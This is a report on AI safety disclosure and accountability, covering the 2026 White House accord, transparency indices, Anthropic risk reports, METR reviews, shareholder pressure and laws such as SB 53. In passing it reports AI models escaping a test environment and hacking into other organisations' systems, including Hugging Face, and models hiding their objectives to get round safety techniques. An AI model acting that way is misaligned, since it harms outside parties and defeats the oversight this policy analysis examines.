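The July version of that promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company did not have to report on a model that only matched its rivals' best. The September version compared a new model with the same company's previous best. OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

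At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen had published one by the spring of 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than most of those from 2023, because it was for a specific document by a specific date. But a company could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, and each company judged for itself when this applied.

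President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the 2023 commitments in place. In 2026 he signed an order that lets developers voluntarily submit a model for government review. The order gives the government 30 days for the review, a shorter period than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 promises. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets of promises, did not sign the accord.

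webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text, which is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives all their reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

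None of these steps involves publishing anything. The auditor reports to the company's board, so outsiders will hear of a bad finding only if the company decides to tell them. In this respect the accord offers the public less than the 2023 commitments did.

The clause on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Internal safety teams are of little use if managers can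 ignore them, as managers at Rana Plaza ignored the engineer who saw cracks in the building.

The accord's independent auditor could provide an outside check, but the text doesn't define independence or specify who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. Another auditor might accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks, and customers might still read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. In either case, the developer would have met the commitment. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does lack such rules.

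Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the same article, the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised to. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start.

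### How companies did on the 2023 commitments

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues did. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or lets outsiders test its models. They then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised.

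The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%.

The worst result was for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores don't show that the weights were easy to steal. Companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and doing so could help attackers. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't build their own models, and another, Meta, let anyone download the weights of its main models. But more than a year after most of the companies had promised to protect model weights, the public could not tell whether most of them had kept that promise.

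Even a high score doesn't show that a commitment changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results anyway. The White House could claim credit for conduct it may not have caused, just as a campaign can claim credit for a report the company was already preparing.

Wang and colleagues blame much of this on how the government designed the commitments, with no mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each company's business, and public evidence that companies have kept them, such as a report six months after signing. The 2026 accord follows little of this advice. It asks the same things of Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, as of OpenAI, and it doesn't ask any company to report publicly on what it has done.

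### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers publish, regardless of what they promised. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. These cover how the company built its main model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards) and what happens after release (usage policies, effects on the economy). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition and compares it with the first two.

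| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | What companies had already published | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for 7, the researchers' own search for 6 | 40 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely because the researchers changed their method, asking companies to fill in reports and then publishing them. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of those earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, close to the 2023 figure. The new information was substantive and included the computing power used for some flagship models, which several companies revealed for the first time. But companies disclosed it because the researchers sent them questions, much as they disclose climate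 data in response to CDP's questionnaires.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed both the companies and the questions. Four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored below the average. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each, and the other two were in a middle group that averaged 36. Without these four, the average would have been about 48, so they account for roughly 7 of the about 17 points lost. Some of the stronger companies from 2024, such as the German developer Aleph Alpha, had also dropped out. The change of companies therefore probably explains about half the fall, perhaps more.

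The new questions explain some of the rest. They required more detail about how companies obtained their data, for example, so a company that published as much as before could lose points. That could easily account for the small losses at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6), but it is a poor explanation for the larger ones at OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37), which faced the same questions. Mistral was also one of the companies that did not write a report in 2025, so the researchers could score only what they found themselves.

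Some companies clearly stopped disclosing information. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it did not, although the questions about computing had barely changed. The evidence therefore supports a real decline in disclosure at several companies, but a much smaller one than the drop from 58 to 40 suggests.

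The index also seems to stop motivating companies to disclose more once they have a middling score. All five Frontier Model Forum members it scored in 2025 ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, which scored 95, did better as a group, perhaps because their customers ask more questions before signing a contract.

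The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades developers from A to F on matters such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control future, more powerful systems. The Transparency Index gives a point for disclosing a fact even if the fact is embarrassing, whereas the institute's experts judge whether the conduct is good enough. Their grades are more useful to someone who wants a verdict but depend more on the views of the panel and on the institute that selects it.

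### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish most of their safety information in system cards, released with individual models. The cards list a wide range of tests, but outsiders often can't make much use of the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies gave limited insight into their methods and too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

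Another weakness of voluntary promises is that the company decides when to publish. A hospital choosing between two models needs their model cards before it signs a contract. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover a period of time instead of a single model. The second, published in August 2026, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. It addresses four kinds of danger, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and automated research, in which AI speeds up AI development.

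Two of the four risk ratings rose, though neither went above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

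The blogger thezvi, who had doubted the value of these reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. A company that wanted only to look good would probably not have published such material. This inference assumes that Anthropic was not leaving out worse things, which outsiders cannot check.

The ratings come closer to being comparable than most AI disclosure, because Anthropic answers the same question in two successive reports. The tests behind them are less stable. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Readers need the evidence as well as the rating, because the evidence can weaken while the rating stays the same.

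### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let outsiders read some of its risk reports before publishing them. The main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first such review. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

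The reviewers said at the time that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Such a developer could leave the most worrying evidence out of the unredacted draft.

In early 2026, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, this one on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

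The next review was much harsher. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first full risk report, published in February 2026, did not adequately support its own conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used the models. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys, because people often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

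The same report also shows why counting redactions is a poor way to measure secrecy. Anthropic had not asked the reviewers to comment on any specific redaction. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the section relied substantially on evidence that the public never saw, including Anthropic's internal tests, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and the survey itself. Anthropic published summaries of the results, and a summary can look complete to readers in a way that a blacked-out paragraph does not.

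### Withheld evidence and the pace of progress

In August, Anthropic said in its second risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

In May METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The August estimate directly addresses that possibility, but outsiders can't easily check it. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI, so the company has to infer the speed-up from internal evidence such as monitoring and staff surveys, and in February it published only summaries of these.

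Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Details of how a company uses AI to improve AI may show rivals which methods work, and a faster race would leave every developer less time to test its models. Publishing the details of the gap in Anthropic's classifiers while it was still open would have shown people seeking help with weapons where to try. The signatories in Seoul had reserved the right to withhold information for reasons like these.

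But a developer would also want to keep this evidence secret to protect its commercial lead, and readers can't tell which motive led to a particular omission. The withheld evidence bears on one of the most important claims a developer can make, and without it other researchers cannot check Anthropic's estimate. A legislator who wants to know whether AI progress is accelerating has to trust the company or a reviewer it chose.

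The case for secrecy is strongest for methods and unfixed weaknesses. It is weaker for aggregate figures, such as an overall rate of progress, and for weaknesses the company has since fixed. Anthropic could probably publish more about both without helping anyone do harm, and could release some of the rest after a delay, once rivals had caught up.

Reviewers can also tell readers how much the missing material matters. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places almost no burden on a company, but it depends on the companies showing the reviewers everything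 that matters. Under a voluntary arrangement, each company decides what to show and whether to take part again.

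## Who can put pressure on an AI developer

A developer can freely withdraw from an outside review unless someone can impose serious consequences for withdrawing. Shareholders, employees, campaigners and state officials have tried to get more information out of AI developers, with very uneven results.

### Votes at the big listed companies

Two early shareholder proposals on AI failed, but with far more support than social and environmental proposals usually get. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple backed a request from the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, for a report on how the company uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. That December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft backed a request from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, for a report on the risks of how the company obtains data for AI.

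Support has since fallen. The average vote for AI proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. A general decline in support for shareholder proposals explains only part of the drop in 2025. Across the 150 largest listed companies in Silicon Valley, average support for proposals on all subjects fell from 20.4% in 2024 to 18.0% in 2025, according to Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025).

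The second drop probably happened because investors proposed different things. Shareholders at the three companies voted on ten or more AI proposals in 2026, the most so far, and some got almost no support. A request that Amazon set up an AI advisory council focused on workers got 0.001% of the vote. Proposals resubmitted from the year before got about the same support as they had then.

| AI proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without the founders' votes |
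|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, effect of data centres on climate goals | 20.1% | 18.4% | 18% |
| Alphabet, same subject | – | 7.4% | About 18% |
| Meta, same subject | – | 6.9% | About 20% |
| Alphabet, risks of how it obtains AI data | 12.4% | 12.3% | About 29% |
| Meta, same subject | 9.9% | 10.2% | About 30% |

The last column shows estimated support without the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's founders control 52.9% of its votes and Meta's founder controls 60.8%, because their shares carry ten votes each. The estimate assumes that they voted all these shares against, and that holders of about 92% of the votes took part. By this estimate, the climate proposal did about as well at Alphabet and Meta as at Amazon, which has one vote per share.

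Founders who hold a majority of the votes can defeat any shareholder proposal. In 2026, all ten proposals at Alphabet and all ten at Meta failed. One at Alphabet, which would have given every share one vote, got 31%, but would have got an estimated 96% without the ten-vote shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). One at Meta asked the company to publish voting results by class of share, to show how shareholders other than the founder had voted.

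The companies' main defence was that they already disclose enough, and all three used it against the climate proposal, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Amazon also tried to exclude seven proposals from its ballot in 2026, and none reached a vote. In 2025, four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude went to a vote.

These proposals covered deepfakes, discrimination, advertising, energy and data. Glass Lewis describes none about the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the topic safety campaigners care about most. Shareholder votes have therefore done little so far to bring about the kind of disclosure found in system cards.

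### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had no public shareholders until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. A company that wants to list must first file a registration statement with the SEC describing its accounts, ownership and risks, and investors can sue over important errors and omissions. The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences, and that doing so even helped it stand out as the careful developer. Anthropic can be held legally liable for the same statements when they appear in a prospectus.

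The first version, filed on 26 October, disclosed Anthropic's finances, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, including $17.0 billion of revenue. It also disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that about 94 of the S-1's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

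Lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what managers expect. The amendments were more useful. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August, Anthropic had judged that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, dated a day earlier, gave a different answer for that model alone. Both can be true, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news.

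Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had praised the August risk report, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

Even a fully candid prospectus covers only what matters to investors. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion and other people would bear the remaining 85%. An investor can therefore reasonably ignore much of the harm that a safety report is meant to describe. Investors also don't need the details of a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or a list of the books used in training, unless these point to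 a lawsuit or a lost sale.

An AI developer's public statements about safety can themselves create risk for its investors. Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies stopped publishing workforce figures to avoid much the same risks.

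New shareholders in Anthropic will have little influence over the company. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so a proposal they oppose can't pass. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Many of the company's strategic business partners hold nonvoting shares, so they can't press for disclosure by voting either. An investor who bought on the first day of trading can't file a proposal under the SEC's current rule before November 2027, and the SEC has proposed abolishing that rule.

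According to AP (2026), OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 to go public but doesn't plan to list until 2027. A prospectus would have to describe its dealings with companies in which its directors and executives have a stake. Campaigners now learn about these dealings mostly from court documents. Their *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after OpenAI restructured, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director held shares.

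### Employees

Employees know what a company has left out of its disclosures, which shareholders and campaigners cannot easily find out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For many of them, the shares were worth more than their salaries. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released former employees from them.

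On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over these risks, support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

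The letter did not lead companies to adopt these principles as a set, but some of its ideas became law. California's 2025 AI safety act protects employees who report serious dangers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on older, more general laws.

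Resignations still draw attention. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic warning that developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. A month later Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". The resignation may have made that sentence harder for the company to leave out, although Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

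Employees have won more freedom to speak, but they have not gotten companies to report regularly. An employee who resigns and speaks out can describe only what they saw at the time, and there is no matching account the next year to compare it with.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the UK parliamentarians

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, despite promising in 2023 and 2024 to report on safety. Anyone could use the model, but Google called the release experimental and said documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

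PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, took up the case. Several dozen of its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. On 29 August the group published an open letter in which 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties accused Google of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and outside testers that had examined each model.

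Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. The dispute was over the meaning of "deployment", which the commitments did not define, so Google could call a model used by millions of people an experiment and still say that it had kept its commitments. The campaigners' demand for a definition and a deadline was therefore more useful than the accusation, because the next dispute would be about whether Google had met the deadline.

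Google published a model card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of its release in November 2025. The letter may have helped. But by then Governor Newsom had signed California's act, which would require such reports from January 2026, so Google had another reason to start publishing them at release.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general could use legal power as well as publicity to put pressure on OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. After investigating for a year and a half, they let the plan go ahead in October 2025 in return for written commitments. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney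 General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these commitments would ensure that the company put safety first. Neighbourhood groups had similarly used bank mergers to obtain commitments from banks.

The commitments cover who makes decisions as well as what OpenAI must publish. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission (that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity), not investors' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that other developers make similar claims about their purpose. Google DeepMind makes its claim on its website and Anthropic in its certificate of incorporation, but neither has backed its claim with a signed agreement like OpenAI's.

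Campaigners use the agreement as a checklist. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 commitments in September. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three. It could only presume compliance on eight more, because OpenAI had published nothing that would show whether it had complied. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. OpenAI met one of those four that month by appointing a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

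The most serious doubt is about the promise to put safety first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face made it public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had told the safety committee about earlier problems. The little that is known about how the committee works came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the committee's chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

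Not For Private Gain calls for the first yearly report to cover eight topics, including when the committee has used its powers and how much money and staff it has. It calls for specific numbers that readers can track from year to year. OpenAI had published no report by September. The agreement doesn't specify what form the report must take, so OpenAI might satisfy the wording with a few pages on its good works.

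Only the attorneys general can enforce the agreement, and they gave up their strongest threat when they let the restructuring proceed. They still have some influence, partly because OpenAI wants to list its shares and other states are watching. A group of 42 attorneys general began investigating the company in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

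### Customers

Business customers could put more pressure on Anthropic than anyone else, because they provide most of its revenue. Their main complaint in 2026 was cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Large buyers routinely ask software suppliers about security and data storage, but the answers usually stay private.

The US government is the clearest example of a buyer demanding documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, to keep ideological bias out of the models they buy. These documents go to the agency, not the public. The government has also punished a supplier for its caution. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for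 mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Sales figures show little sign that customers switch developers over safety. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face became public. He attributed this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models and its terms on retaining customers' data. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models that July, but OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, does not seem to have lost business over it.

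Earlier campaigns had more companies to target, so the campaign on political spending could settle with some and use those to embarrass the rest. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which makes this harder to do with AI developers. Founders can also outvote everyone else at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. But having so few companies makes each one easier to watch. Sixty parliamentarians complained about a model card that was three weeks late, while eBay's transparency reports stopped for years before many people noticed.

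Competition makes developers wary of disclosing, and it also weakens their customers' ability to press for disclosure. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, roughly the number of brands that had joined the Bangladesh Accord by 2015. In principle, they could jointly demand the same safety report. But a brand that moved its orders to a safer factory got much the same shirt, whereas a company that gave up the best model over a missing safety report would leave that model to its competitors.

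## Safety disclosure laws for AI developers and their first test in 2026

Legislators can require disclosure that customers and shareholders have failed to get. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the most serious accidents to the state. Two events tested the law in its first year. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but the incident did not trigger the duty to report.

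### From a veto to a template

California's first attempt, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and keep a way to shut their models down. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

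A working group of experts then advised the state. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust, but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so they would design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and the government would check their claims. The group endorsed no particular bill, but Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, according to a California Senate press release.

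California's legislature weakened its AI safety bill before passing it. The July 2025 version required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

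The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. According to its opening findings, major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The existing frameworks may also have made it easier to drop the audits, because legislators could settle for something the companies already did.

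### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The safety duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

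A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

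The company must also comply with the framework it has published. This is the largest change from the voluntary period, when a framework was only a promise. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these summaries is enough. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

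The law defines deployment, which the Seoul commitments did not. A developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card would probably have broken the law, though a company could still claim that the public was helping it evaluate the model.

Some reports go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports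 under California's records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if it was preparing to list its shares.

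### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form rather different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as one regulatory template. The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That support should make the law harder to undo than the SEC's climate rule, which was adopted on a party-line vote.

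The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and was published in July 2025.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
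| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each release | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary, as the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
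| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way of verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, and can presumably hire a more lenient one the next year. The auditor also checks only whether the company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. The chemical industry's certification worked in much the same way and had no clear benefit.

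### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for such models to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

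OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card released with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

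The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the same documents ambiguous.

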